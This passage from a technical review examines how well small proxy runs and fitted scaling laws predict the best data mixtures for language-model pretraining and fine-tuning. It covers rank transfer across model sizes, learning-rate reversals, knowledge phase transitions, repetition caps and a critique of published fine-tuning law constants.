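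The evidence is strongest for predicting results on new mixtures at a fixed scale. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) randomly split their mixtures into a fitting set and a test set. With six or eight text domains and models of a single size, fitting on about 20 mixtures was enough to bring the test error close to its minimum. With three or four domains, about ten were enough, even though the test models were also larger than those used for fitting.

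### Ranking mixtures across model sizes

Developers can test whether a ranking of mixtures holds at larger scale by training a small and a large model on each of many mixtures and comparing the two rankings, which requires no surrogate. Chen and colleagues did this for *Olmix* with proxies of 1, 15, 30 and 60 million parameters and targets of one billion, all trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. The rank correlation with the targets was 0.73 for the one-million-parameter proxies and at least 0.89 for the larger ones. They chose 30 million parameters, where the correlation was 0.896. Each proxy of that size takes about a thousandth of the target's computation, so the 75 runs they recommend for 24 domains use about 7% of the computation of one target run.

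*RegMix* successfully used proxy models labeled "1M", but Chen and colleagues examined its public code and found that the "1M" model has closer to 15 million parameters. The difference may arise because *RegMix* counts only parameters outside the embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers). Its success is therefore not evidence that a true one-million-parameter proxy is large enough, and it does not contradict the weak result at that size.

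Mao and Du fitted surrogates to the 512 smallest models in the *RegMix* runs and compared each surrogate's predicted order with the observed order at three model sizes. The table gives the rank correlations, with 95% intervals for the largest models. The sparse Scheffé polynomial is the second-order polynomial with its weakest terms set to zero.

| Surrogate | "1M" models, 256 mixtures | 60M models, 256 mixtures | 1B models, 64 mixtures |
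|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.962 (0.913 to 0.982) |
| Sparse second-order Scheffé | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.975 (0.949 to 0.985) |
| First-order Scheffé | 0.902 | 0.892 | 0.879 (0.767 to 0.942) |

In the first column only the mixtures are new, and in the others the scale changes too. Moving to 60 million parameters made almost no difference. At one billion, the polynomial appears to overtake the trees, but the intervals overlap, and Mao and Du conclude only that the two perform comparably. The polynomial's scores of 0.937 and 0.975 come from different sets of mixtures, so the increase doesn't show that it predicts large models better than the small ones it was fitted to.

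A surrogate with a correlation this high can still lead to a mediocre choice of mixture. Suppose it orders the worst 48 of 64 mixtures perfectly but reverses the order of the best 16. The mixture it ranks first is then only the sixteenth-best, yet its rank correlation is 0.969 and it orders 94.0% of all pairs correctly. On the largest models, Mao and Du found that the trees ordered 92.7% of pairs correctly and the polynomial 93.7%.

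Random mixtures make this kind of error easy to miss. Some consist mostly of one unsuitable domain and do badly at every model size, so any reasonable surrogate ranks them near the bottom. The good mixtures have similar losses, and small changes in what a larger model learns can reorder them. If the best 16 differ by less than the noise between runs, ranking them in the wrong order doesn't matter. To check whether they do, a developer has to train several large models on mixtures near the top, which few studies do.

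*Olmix* gives a small example in its comparison of separate, group and single fits. Among 30-million-parameter models, mixtures from better fits gave better results. Among one-billion-parameter models, the mixture from the group fits no longer outperformed the one from the single fit, which Chen and colleagues attribute to noise in the transfer between sizes.

Reusing a mixture on a larger model should be less risky when the two models are closer in size. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture found with an 8-billion-parameter model was used to train a 16-billion-parameter model in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. It did better than a hand-tuned mixture, though this doesn't show that it was the best mixture for the larger model.

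### Laws that include model size and training data

A ranking doesn't tell a developer what loss to expect, or whether the best mixture itself moves as training grows. For that, the formula needs the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Shukor and colleagues start from a standard scaling law, in which loss falls towards a floor as N and D increase, and add the mixture term of the additive law given earlier. The full law is

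L = E + 1 / (C_1 p_1^γ_1 + ... + C_m p_m^γ_m) + A / N^α + B / D^β.

It has 2m + 5 parameters per task, or 19 for seven domains. Its best mixture doesn't change with scale. In the joint law, the mixture also affects how much the loss depends on size and data. It replaces the constants A and B with

A(p) = (a_1 p_1 + ... + a_m p_m)^u and B(p) = (b_1 p_1 + ... + b_m p_m)^v.

This raises the number of parameters to 4m + 5, or 33 for seven domains.

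A simplified example shows how the joint law moves the optimum. Take two domains with shares x and 1 − x, ignore model size, and let the part of the loss that depends on the mixture be

1 / (√x + √(1 − x)) + (3x + (1 − x)) / √D.

The first term favours an even split, while the second favours the second domain but shrinks as training gets longer. At D = 100 (in arbitrary units), the best share of the first domain is 27%. With 25 times as much data, it is 44%, and keeping the 27% from the short runs would make the loss 0.013 higher than at 44%.

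Shukor and colleagues tested both laws on larger models than those used to fit them, trained on more tokens and with new mixtures. The errors below are averages over domains, as a percentage of the observed loss.

| Kind of model | Sizes used in the fit | Held-out runs | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 7 domains | 412M to 1.4B | 4 mixtures at 3B, 1 at 7B | 1.39% | 1.30% |
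| Text and images, 3 domains | 106M to 932M | 8 mixtures at 2.3B, 4 at 8B | 0.62% | 0.58% |
| Vision, 4 domains | 89M to 531M | 8 mixtures at 1.1B | 2.55% | 2.21% |

These are good forecasts for models up to five or eight times larger than the largest fitted ones, but the individual errors behind the averages vary widely. For text, the additive law was more accurate than the joint law on five of the seven domains, but it missed by 4.45% on Wikipedia, compared with 2.09% for the joint law. On a loss of 2.0, an error of 1.4% is 0.028, which could easily exceed the difference between two good mixtures. An error that was the same for every mixture wouldn't affect which one is chosen, but only one mixture was tested at seven billion parameters, which isn't enough to tell whether the error is the same.

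The mixtures also covered a limited region, because Shukor and colleagues took them from a grid that gives every domain at least 10% of the data. With seven domains, such mixtures make up less than 0.1% of the simplex by volume. A fine-tuning set with 3% safety examples would lie outside such a region, so these tests provide little evidence about it.

To test the recommended mixtures, Shukor and colleagues trained four seven-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each. One used the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss over the training domains, and another used the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small set of assistant-style examples that was not among those domains. The other two used equal shares and the natural shares. The model trained on the OpenHermes mixture scored 37% on the MMLU exam, compared with 32% for the average-loss mixture, 30% for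 equal shares and 25% for the natural shares. Its median score over a broader set of tasks was 58%, while the others scored between 52% and 56%. A developer can choose pretraining data by their predicted effect on a later use, though each result comes from one run.

For models trained on text and images, the mixtures recommended by the two laws performed about equally well. The joint law predicted that larger models need more text and that longer training needs less interleaved text-and-image data, but adjusting the mixture accordingly brought little benefit over the range tested. The additive law's single mixture may therefore be good enough when the change in scale is moderate.

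#### New modalities and languages

Two studies from October 2026 tested more elaborate laws on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters and use only a few for each token. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, fitted 268 runs on text, images and audio. They keep the standard law for each modality but replace N and D with effective amounts:

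N_eff = N exp(c(1 − p)) and D_eff = U φ(r) exp(v_1 p_1 + v_2 p_2).

Here p is the share of the modality whose loss the law predicts, and p_1 and p_2 are the shares of the other two. U is the number of unique tokens in that modality, r is the number of passes through them, and φ(r) is the equivalent number of passes over fresh data. A negative c means that other modalities take up capacity. With the fitted values, a modality with a 10% share has the equivalent of 66% of the model's parameters if it is text, 47% if it is images and 19% if it is audio.

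Khandelwal and colleagues fitted their law to models with up to 8.3 billion parameters, then used it to predict the losses of three new runs that were not part of the fit. The first run trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model from scratch on 200 billion tokens, 92.5% of them text. The other two continued the training of an existing text model on 50 billion tokens, with text shares of 20% and 80%. Eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the observed values, and six were within 1.1%. They also report a correlation of 0.999, but the three modalities have such different losses that even a law that left out the mixture could reach a high correlation.

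The law's one large error was in predicting text loss for the run that continued training a text model on data with only 20% text. That loss rose sharply and didn't settle. The law adds the text tokens from both stages together and ignores their order. Fine-tuning also starts from a trained model and may change the data mixture abruptly, so a formula that only counts total tokens could miss the same kind of forgetting.

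Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, 2026) trained 64 configurations that varied the number of active parameters, experts and languages, and fitted a law that predicts the loss on each language. They tested the law on configurations left out of the fit, which had the largest size, the most experts or the most languages. They also tested it on a model with about twice the active parameters, trained on 68.7 billion tokens, more than twice as many as in the longest fitted run. The table gives the typical error in the predicted loss.

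| Law | Left-out configurations | Larger model and longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier law on the left-out configurations | 0.046 | 0.247 |
| Basic version of the new law | 0.051 | 0.279 |
| With interactions between size, data and number of languages | 0.037 | 0.316 |
| With interactions and repetition | 0.033 | 0.173 |

The interaction terms improved predictions for the left-out configurations but worsened them for the larger model. Testing on a held-out edge of a grid is therefore a weak substitute for testing well beyond the grid. The largest errors occurred for languages whose text the long training run repeated many times. Adding a term for repetition removed almost half of the error, but the remaining error was still five times as large as on the left-out configurations.

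Dag and colleagues also trained models on changed language mixtures. The fitted law still applied to these mixtures, with 74% lower error than the best earlier law. This suggests that a law can predict results for mixtures that differ in kind from those used to fit it, though a relative improvement doesn't show whether the predictions are accurate enough to choose between similar mixtures.

### When the order depends on the learning rate

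Proxy studies usually train on every mixture with the same learning rate, which scales each parameter update, to make the comparison fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, show that the choice of learning rate can change which dataset performs better. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and on a version with more duplicates removed. DCLM did better at one common learning rate, and the further deduplicated version did better at a slightly higher one, on both validation loss and benchmark scores. They used three random seeds for each setting.

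They explain the reversal with a single training step. For a learning rate η, the change in validation loss is approximately

−ηa + η²b / 2.

The number a measures how closely the step's direction matches the direction that lowers validation loss, and b measures how strongly the loss curves upwards along the step. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and b = 4, while dataset B has a = 0.8 and b = 1. At a step size of η = 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.080 and B by 0.075. At η = 0.2, A lowers it by 0.12 and B by 0.14, because the loss curves upwards less along B's step.

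Developers usually tune the target run's learning rate to the chosen data, so Wang and colleagues define the best dataset as the one that gives the lowest loss after tuning for each dataset separately. They propose training the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, roughly 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ for pretraining. The first term then dominates, so the ranking depends mainly on how well each dataset agrees with the validation data. They prove, for a simplified type of network with random, fixed features, that two datasets will very probably rank as they would in an infinitely wide network if the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough.

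The experiments covered 23 datasets and more than 20,000 training runs. Ten of the datasets were different domain mixtures from the Pile, and the others differed in source, filtering or removal of duplicates. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small proxies and tuned larger models was below 0.75. With rates under 10⁻⁴, it exceeded 0.92 for all three proxy architectures. The experiments also measured regret, which is how much higher a large model's validation loss is on the best of the proxies' few top-ranked datasets than on the best dataset overall. Regret could exceed 0.25 with standard learning rates and was consistently smaller with tiny ones.

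These results look worse for ordinary proxies than the correlation of about 0.90 in *Olmix*. However, the goals differ because Wang and colleagues tuned each target to its data, and the datasets differ because most of theirs were not mixtures of the same domains. Shukor and colleagues compared a constant learning rate with one that falls gradually during training, on four domains, and found that the best mixture according to the additive law hardly changed. The two mixtures were (0.34, 0.17, 0.32, 0.17) and (0.35, 0.18, 0.30, 0.17). The best domain shares may depend less on such training choices than the best filtering or duplicate removal does, but nobody has compared the two directly.

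A proxy trained with a tiny learning rate ends with a loss far from that of a normally trained model, so a developer can use it to rank datasets but not to forecast a loss or a refusal rate. In fine-tuning, a tiny learning rate could change the model's behaviour so little that differences between mixtures would be too small to measure on a few hundred prompts. Wang and colleagues tested only pretraining with a single pass through the data, and they consider repeated data an open problem.

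### Facts that small models never learn

A larger model may learn from a domain even when the smaller proxy models learned nothing from it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, using invented biographies. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, with wording that varies between appearances. The researchers mixed the biographies with educational web text and tested how many of the facts a model could complete correctly.

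Models with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens including 320,000 biographies, had near-zero recall accuracy when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture. Accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. When Gu and colleagues kept the share fixed and increased the model size, accuracy jumped from near zero to above 60% past a certain size. Longer training didn't help below the threshold. At a share of 20%, a 70-million-parameter model's accuracy was still near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

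Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing a model to someone packing a knapsack. The model can store only a limited amount of information, M, and training fills that space with whatever lowers the loss most. Suppose the biographies have share r, and each fact appears with frequency p within them. One more unit of storage for facts lowers the average loss by rp. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as C + A M^(−α), one more unit for web text lowers the average loss by

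(1 − r) α A M^(−α−1).

As long as the second amount is larger, all the space goes to web text and the model learns no biographies. Because extra capacity for web text becomes less useful as M grows, a larger model reaches the point where facts are worth storing at a lower share. For small r, the threshold share is proportional to

1 / (p M^(α+1)).

Gu and colleagues estimated α as 0.283 from the loss on web text, which gives an exponent of 1.283. When they measured the threshold directly, using biographies that appeared at different frequencies, the exponent was 1.152. With these exponents, the threshold share would be about 57 to 90 times lower for a target with one billion parameters than for a proxy with 30 million. A domain of rare facts could therefore provide no benefit to any proxy at a share of 5% but still help the target at 0.1%. A surrogate fitted to those proxies would show no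 benefit from the domain, so a mixture chosen with it might leave the domain out.

The capacity theory of Dai and Zheng predicts smooth changes instead, because the skills in each domain vary widely in frequency and a model gradually learns more of them as the domain's share grows. The biographies all appear equally often, so they become worth learning at about the same point. Gu and colleagues accept that a varied source such as Wikipedia may not show a visible jump, because its facts have different thresholds. A large model can still learn a particular fact that a small one misses.

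Some evidence suggests that this shifts the best mixture in practice. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* reports that the best share of knowledge data rises with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code fall. However, thresholds also occur in mathematics. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps when models learned to calculate the slope of a line from examples within a larger mathematics corpus.

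Below the threshold, dropping some of the facts can increase the number learned. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model stayed near zero accuracy even when they made up 30% of the training mixture. Gu and colleagues then removed half of the biographies, so each remaining one appeared twice as often. Accuracy over the full original set, including the removed half, rose to 37%, and general ability stayed within the limits they had set. A developer who sees no effect from a small domain could therefore try a proxy run on part of it before concluding that its data are useless.

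### Scarce data repeated too often

A mixture chosen in short proxy runs can repeat a small domain too many times in a longer target run. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by changing only the training length. They mixed WikiText, 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles, with abundant web text and measured the loss on held-out WikiText. At 232 million training tokens, a 1.17-billion-parameter model did best when trained on WikiText alone, or about two passes through it. For the same model at the target length of 3.74 billion tokens, the best share of WikiText was 15%, or about five passes. Keeping the short run's mixture at that length would have meant 32 passes.

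Zhou and colleagues address this by shrinking the datasets along with the run. If a proxy trains on one sixteenth of the target's tokens, it also uses one sixteenth of each dataset, so a given share leads to the same number of passes in both runs. The table shows how far the predicted share was from the best one for the 1.17-billion-parameter model. For predictions from proxy runs of several lengths, they fitted a straight line to the best shares or numbers of passes and extended it to the target.

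| Lengths used | Tokens per mixture, as a share of the target run | Error with full datasets | Error with shrunken datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 6% | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1/16 and 1/8 | 19% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | 44% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 1/16 to 1/2 | 94% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With shrunken datasets, runs at one short length are almost as informative as runs at two lengths with full datasets, and they use about a third of the tokens. The percentages count one run per length, but finding the best share requires runs on a series of mixtures. Ten mixtures at one sixteenth of the target length use 63% of the tokens of a full run. The method failed for a small model with 30 million parameters. That model needed about 24 passes through WikiText at the target length, so the shrunken dataset had too little unique text, and the predicted share was off by 0.55.

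Adding scarce domains also requires more runs. When Zhou and colleagues added medical abstracts as a third source, runs at one shrunken length gave a predicted optimum of 85% web text for a 757-million-parameter model, although 65% was best. Using two lengths was enough to recover the best mixture. All these optima minimize loss on the scarce sources alone, and a developer who also cares about ordinary web text would probably prefer fewer passes over the scarce data.

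The best number of passes through the data depends on the domain and the model. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass through image data is worth 63% of a pass through new data, a third 23% and a fifth 3%. The value of audio falls more slowly, to 43% for the third pass and 14% for the fifth. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer passes when all sizes trained on the same number of tokens. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports the opposite trend for mathematics, but its training length grows in proportion to model size, so both findings can be true.

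*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) includes data repetition in its scaling law, then solves for the best share of scarce data given the total number of training tokens and the amount of scarce data. In an experiment with two scarce sources, using the law to choose the number of passes over each source separately worked better than the best mixture from a grid that kept the sources' shares proportional to their sizes.

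The cap on repetition in *Olmix* is a simpler safeguard. If domain j has N_j tokens, the run uses R tokens and the developer allows at most k passes, the optimizer must obey

p_j ≤ k N_j / R.

With two million tokens of refusals, a run of 100 million tokens and k = 4, refusals can make up at most 8% of the mixture. Chen and colleagues tested where to apply this cap by training one-billion-parameter models on the resulting mixtures. Lower scores are better.

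| Where the cap applies | Most passes through any domain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the proxy mixtures | 5 | 0.775 |
| Only to the final choice | 4 | 0.765 |
| To both | 4 | 0.786 |

Capping only the proxy mixtures didn't keep the final mixture within the limit. Capping both the proxies and the final mixture gave the worst score, probably because the proxies then covered less of the simplex. Chen and colleagues therefore cap only the final mixture. As they raised the cap k from 2 to 5 and then removed it, the recommended share of software development pages rose steadily and that of literature fell. Under a tight cap, literature had replaced more useful data that had run out.

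The cap stops the optimizer from recommending 32 passes, but the fourth pass still counts as much as the first. The cap also rules out many passes where they help, as with the biographies, which Gu and colleagues often repeated about 100 times in training. For a small fine-tuning domain, a developer could combine the two remedies by shrinking the datasets in the proxy runs to match the target run's repetition, then capping the domain's final share so that its data is repeated no more than in those proxy runs.

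## Experiments on supervised fine-tuning mixtures

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a model that already has most of its abilities, so the data mixture affects what the model loses as well as what it learns. For example, a model that learned to write code in pretraining can probably still do so after fine-tuning on data without code, although the other fine-tuning data may weaken that ability.

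Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured such losses in 1,500 runs. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, with up to 5% of the original pretraining data mixed in. For each kind of text, they fitted

L_after = L_before + A D^β / ((1 + Bp) N)^α + E.

L_before and L_after are the losses on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning. D is the number of unique fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of pretraining data. Refitting the law to random resamples of the runs gave an estimated average error of about 0.5%.

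For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74. A 1% share of pretraining data therefore reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times as large, and it cuts the middle term to a quarter of its value at 0%. At a share of 12.5%, only 4% of that term remains. A developer who varies shares in steps of one eighth would have no measurements between 0% and 12.5%, where nearly all of the reduction happens. These runs used plain text and measured only loss, so the numbers may not carry over to instruction data.

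Fine-tuning also takes little compute. *MSFT* (Koh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it took about 0.01% of the training compute of OLMo 2, an open model, so thirteen such runs would take about 0.13%. A developer who can fine-tune the target model several times doesn't have to rely on smaller proxy models.

Developers have fewer choices of small proxy model for fine-tuning than for pretraining, where they can train a new model with 30 million parameters. A fine-tuning proxy must already be pretrained, preferably on data similar to the target model's, and public model families rarely include a tiny version. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *FastMix* that, in their industrial experience, proxies below half a billion parameters gave very noisy mixture shares, even with the *RegMix* method. In *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, Chen and colleagues estimated how much each of 17 training datasets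 influenced each benchmark. Fewer datasets mattered at seven billion parameters than at half a billion, while the pattern at three billion was fairly close to the one at seven billion.

When datasets are small, predicting the outcome of a mixture also requires accounting for the length of training. Koh and colleagues mixed ten datasets in equal parts and found that Qwen3 8B did best on algebra problems after 1.25 passes through the data, but on science questions after 2.75. Removing the dataset that overfitted first moved the best stopping points for the other tasks by an average of 0.91 passes across the models they tested. A mixture chosen using a surrogate fitted at one training length could easily overfit at another.

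### A law with transfer between domains

In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues combine two earlier findings. Fine-tuning loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of data, and data from one domain can stand in for a smaller amount of data from another. Their law for domain i is

L_i = C_i (N_i + k_i (N − N_i)^α_i)^(−β_i) + E_i.

N_i is the number of tokens from domain i, and N is the total. The term k_i (N − N_i)^α_i converts all the other data into an equivalent amount of data from domain i. The law has five constants per domain and, like *BIMIX*, treats the other domains as interchangeable.

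The first run uses n tokens from each of K domains. Li and colleagues then change one domain at a time to n/3, n/2, 2n and 3n tokens, keeping the others at n. This takes 4K + 1 runs, or 13 for three domains and 25 for six. Their domains were instructions, mathematics and code, with n = 660,000. After fitting the constants, they choose the mixture that minimizes the sum of the predicted losses for the planned amount of data. That amount was up to 200 million tokens, about 100 times as much as in the first run.

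### What the thirteen runs can determine

Li and colleagues publish the constants for Llama 3.2-3B. The last two columns give the transfer term for the first run, one calculated with N in tokens and the other with N in millions of tokens.

| Domain | C | k | α | β | E | Transfer, N in tokens | Transfer, N in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.1562 | 0.1948 | 0.5288 | 0.0510 | 1.0967 | 336 | 226,000 |
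| Mathematics | 0.7512 | 0.0401 | 0.4467 | 0.0430 | 1.4934 | 22 | 45,000 |
| Code | 0.9820 | 0.1235 | 0.5235 | 0.0439 | 1.2679 | 198 | 143,000 |

If N counts tokens, the 1.32 million tokens of mathematics and code are worth only 336 tokens of instructions. The predicted loss on instructions is then

1.1562 × 660,336^(−0.0510) + 1.0967 = 1.680.

Leaving out the transfer changes this by less than 0.00002, so the law is practically a sum of separate curves, each depending on one domain's tokens. Yet Li and colleagues observed that extra instruction data also lowered the loss on mathematics and code.

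The constants also don't match the perplexities in the paper's appendix. For mathematics, the law's floor is 1.493, but the model trained on 200 million tokens of the recommended mixture had a perplexity of 1.464. If the law instead predicts the logarithm of perplexity, its floor corresponds to a perplexity of 4.45, three times the measured value.

Counting N in millions gives more plausible results. The three formulas predict 2.260, 2.256 and 2.259 for the first run. Losses on three different domains would be unlikely to agree so closely, but three curves fitted to the same overall perplexity would, because they all include the first run. Li and colleagues do plot overall perplexity for these runs. On this reading, transfer adds about a third to the instruction data. The reading remains uncertain because they report a higher overall perplexity, 2.515, for a larger run of five million tokens.

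With either unit, the fit can't determine k and α separately. The other domains supply 1.32 million tokens in all five runs used for a domain, so the transfer term is constant. A transfer of 226,000 tokens fits equally well with α = 0, 0.5288 or 1 if k changes to match. In a run of 200 million tokens with equal shares, these values of α give transfers into instructions of 0.2, 2.6 and 22.8 million tokens respectively, compared with 66.7 million tokens of instructions. The choice of α therefore matters most when a developer uses the law as intended, to extrapolate to more data.

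Five losses thus determine at most four numbers (C, β, E and the size of the transfer), which leaves only one measurement to reveal a bad fit. Even these four are loosely determined, because with β near 0.05 the curve is almost a straight line in log N_i, and a change in C can largely offset a change in E.

In the runs that vary the amount of code, the amount of instruction data stays fixed while the total amount of other data varies. Fitting the instruction law to the instruction losses from all 13 runs would therefore separate k from α without any new training.

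### The grid test

To test the recommended mixtures, Li and colleagues trained four models, with half a billion to eight billion parameters, on a grid of 21 mixtures at each of three data budgets. Each domain's share ranged from 12.5% to 75% in steps of 12.5 percentage points. On average, the recommended mixture's overall perplexity was 0.66% above the lowest on the grid. The gap grew from 0.27% at five million tokens to 0.65% at 20 million and 1.08% at 200 million. On individual domains, the recommended mixture's perplexity averaged 1.9% above the lowest that any grid mixture achieved on that domain.

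Whether 0.66% is small depends on how much the 21 mixtures differ. Li and colleagues plot their results as surfaces but give no number for the worst or average mixture. They also didn't include equal shares in this comparison. With the published constants and N in tokens, the law's predicted best mixture at five million tokens is about 41% instructions, 26% mathematics and 33% code, which is not far from equal shares. The test shows that the predicted mixture performs well, but equal shares might have done as well and wouldn't have required the 13 runs.

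Li and colleagues also found that the best mixture on the grid changed with the data budget, and they conclude that the best shares depend on scale. But under their published constants, the recommended shares move by less than one percentage point between five and 200 million tokens if N is measured in tokens, and by about two points if N is measured in millions. Shifts large enough to appear on a grid with steps of 12.5 points must come from noise or from an effect the law doesn't include.

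The grid required 252 training runs. Li and colleagues could have used these runs to test the law's predictions on untried mixtures, but they used them only to judge the recommended mixture, so the law's accuracy across the full range of mixtures remains unknown.

### Lower loss, but not always higher scores

Li and colleagues next reweighted Tülu 3, using six of its skills as domains. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, their method cut mathematics from 57.8% of the tokens to 12.8%. It raised safety from 4.7% to 25.3% and precise instruction following from 2.1% to 15.6%. Precise instruction following covers requests with checkable conditions, such as a word limit, and IFEval is a benchmark for it. The table compares the original mixture with the new one.

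| Model | Average perplexity | Average score on six tests | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 2.162 to 2.150 | 50.1 to 50.4 | 54.5 to 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 2.127 to 2.080 | 61.1 to 63.8 | 65.3 to 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 2.165 to 2.133 | 64.4 to 68.0 | 57.7 to 61.3 |

IFEval scores fell sharply for both Llama models, although the new mixture had far more data for precise instruction following, the skill IFEval tests. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had to repeat the few available examples many times. Ordinary overfitting does not fully explain the 70-billion-parameter model's result, because its perplexity on held-out examples of precise instruction following improved from 2.167 to 2.056 while its IFEval score dropped by 14 points. A surrogate that predicted this perplexity perfectly would still have led the developer to favor the mixture with the lower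 IFEval score.

The gain in that model's average score came entirely from HumanEval, the code-writing test, where its score rose from 44.5 to 68.3 even though the share of code had fallen. The average over the other five tests dropped from 64.4 to 62.9.

The researchers also trained each model on two other mixtures, one with equal numbers of tokens per domain and one with equal numbers of examples per domain, for four mixtures in all. The rank correlation between low perplexity and high average score was 0.8 for the smallest model, 0 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the largest. With only four mixtures, each correlation is very imprecise, but together they give little reason to treat perplexity as a substitute for scores.

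The result was worse on a second collection, Orca, whose four domains are older instruction collections that each contain many kinds of task. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the recommended mixture had the lowest perplexity (1.643) but an average score of only 54.8, while the original mixture had the best score (57.2) despite having the highest perplexity (1.668). Most of the difference in scores comes from a measure that combines toxicity and truthfulness tests. Li and colleagues advise developers to define domains by skill, so that they can choose validation data that resembles the final test.

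#### A medical target

Li and colleagues also looked for the mixture of general instructions and medical questions that gives the best medical performance. For a budget of ten million tokens, their method recommended 67.7% general data. The resulting model had a perplexity of 5.42 and an accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 5.48 and 76.4% for a model trained only on medical questions. On a test of 500 questions, that gap in accuracy would be two answers. Replacing two thirds of the medical data therefore did no visible harm, but this comparison can't establish whether 20% or 50% general data would do better.

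The law for medical loss can't produce this recommendation by itself. Replacing y medical tokens with general ones changes the effective amount of medical data by k y^α − y, which is largest at y = (kα)^(1/(1−α)). The fitting procedure requires that transferred data never count for more than the original 660,000 tokens. If α is also between 0 and 1, as Li and colleagues assume in their proof of convexity, the best y is at most 243,000 tokens, or 2.4% of the budget.

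The recommendation may instead come from adding two curves fitted to the same medical loss, one for changes in general data and one for changes in medical data. This would be consistent with the earlier sign that the three published curves describe one overall perplexity.

### Predicting scores directly

Other fine-tuning studies fit surrogate models to scores. *A helps B while B hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) predicts accuracy on a task absent from the training data. *DaMo* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) predicts ten benchmark scores for models that act as mobile phone assistants. *DomainPilot* (FastMix and Zhang, 2026) uses a single run to choose a mixture. The table shows how the researchers checked their results.

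| Work | Data groups | Runs used | Check on other mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 3 or 6 | 13 or 25 | Recommended mixture only |
| Bethune and colleagues | 2 | 125 per kind of text | Resampling of the fitted runs |
| Siboni and Rostami | 7 per target task | 94 mixtures per model and corpus | Predictions recorded before the test runs |
| Shi and colleagues | 12 | 250 | Cross-validation, then 50 new mixtures |
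| Tan and colleagues | 8 | 1 | Final model only |
| Zhang | 8 | 1 | Final model only |

Siboni and Rostami provide the cleanest test. They used GPT-5-mini to turn neuroscience papers into eight types of exercise, such as definitions, questions that combine several facts, and critiques of methods. Each run used 6,000 examples, split equally among the chosen types, with the target type left out. Their surrogate is

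accuracy = μ + β_1 z_1 + ... + β_7 z_7,

where z_j is 1 if the mixture includes type j and 0 otherwise. The formula predicts which types to include but not their shares. On unseen mixtures, it explained 77% of the variation in accuracy for Qwen3-32B and 75% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Adding a term for every pair of types raised these figures to 84% and 85%. On a second, smaller corpus of medical abstracts, the pair terms lowered the figure from 56% to 52%.

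For each target, they kept the types with positive coefficients and recorded the predicted gain over using all seven types. They then trained models on both mixtures with three random seeds. Across eight cases, the predicted gains were off by 2.3 percentage points on average. Predicting no change would have given an average error of 6.2 points, and the best constant prediction, chosen after the results were known, would have given 4.8.

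Most of the gain came from dropping critiques, which lowered accuracy on questions that combine facts by almost ten points relative to an average type of training data. Qwen3-32B answered 34% of those questions correctly when trained on the selected mixture, compared with 22% when trained on all the data.

The coefficients carried over well between model sizes. Mixtures selected with the 32-billion-parameter model beat the full set in 11 of 12 cases on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At 32 billion parameters, a surrogate fitted to only 24 randomly chosen runs kept 96% of the gain, and 24 runs took about 22 GPU-hours. The coefficients did not carry over reliably to the medical abstracts, so a developer with new data will probably need new runs.

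The study's use for general fine-tuning is limited because the selected mixtures lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 2.4 points on average and because an automatic rule graded the open answers. The rule marked an answer as correct when it was similar enough to a reference written by GPT-5-mini. When Siboni and Rostami counted only one-sentence answers, the two largest effects remained but two others disappeared or reversed. Some gains may therefore reflect the format of the answers more than their content.

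#### A neural network as surrogate

Shi and colleagues chose a small neural network because scores didn't follow smooth curves. On one dataset, the score for planning phone tasks rose and then fell steeply as training continued. When two datasets were mixed, the score for recognizing apps went up and down as their proportions changed. Neither the log-linear law nor a power law in the domain's own share can represent that pattern.

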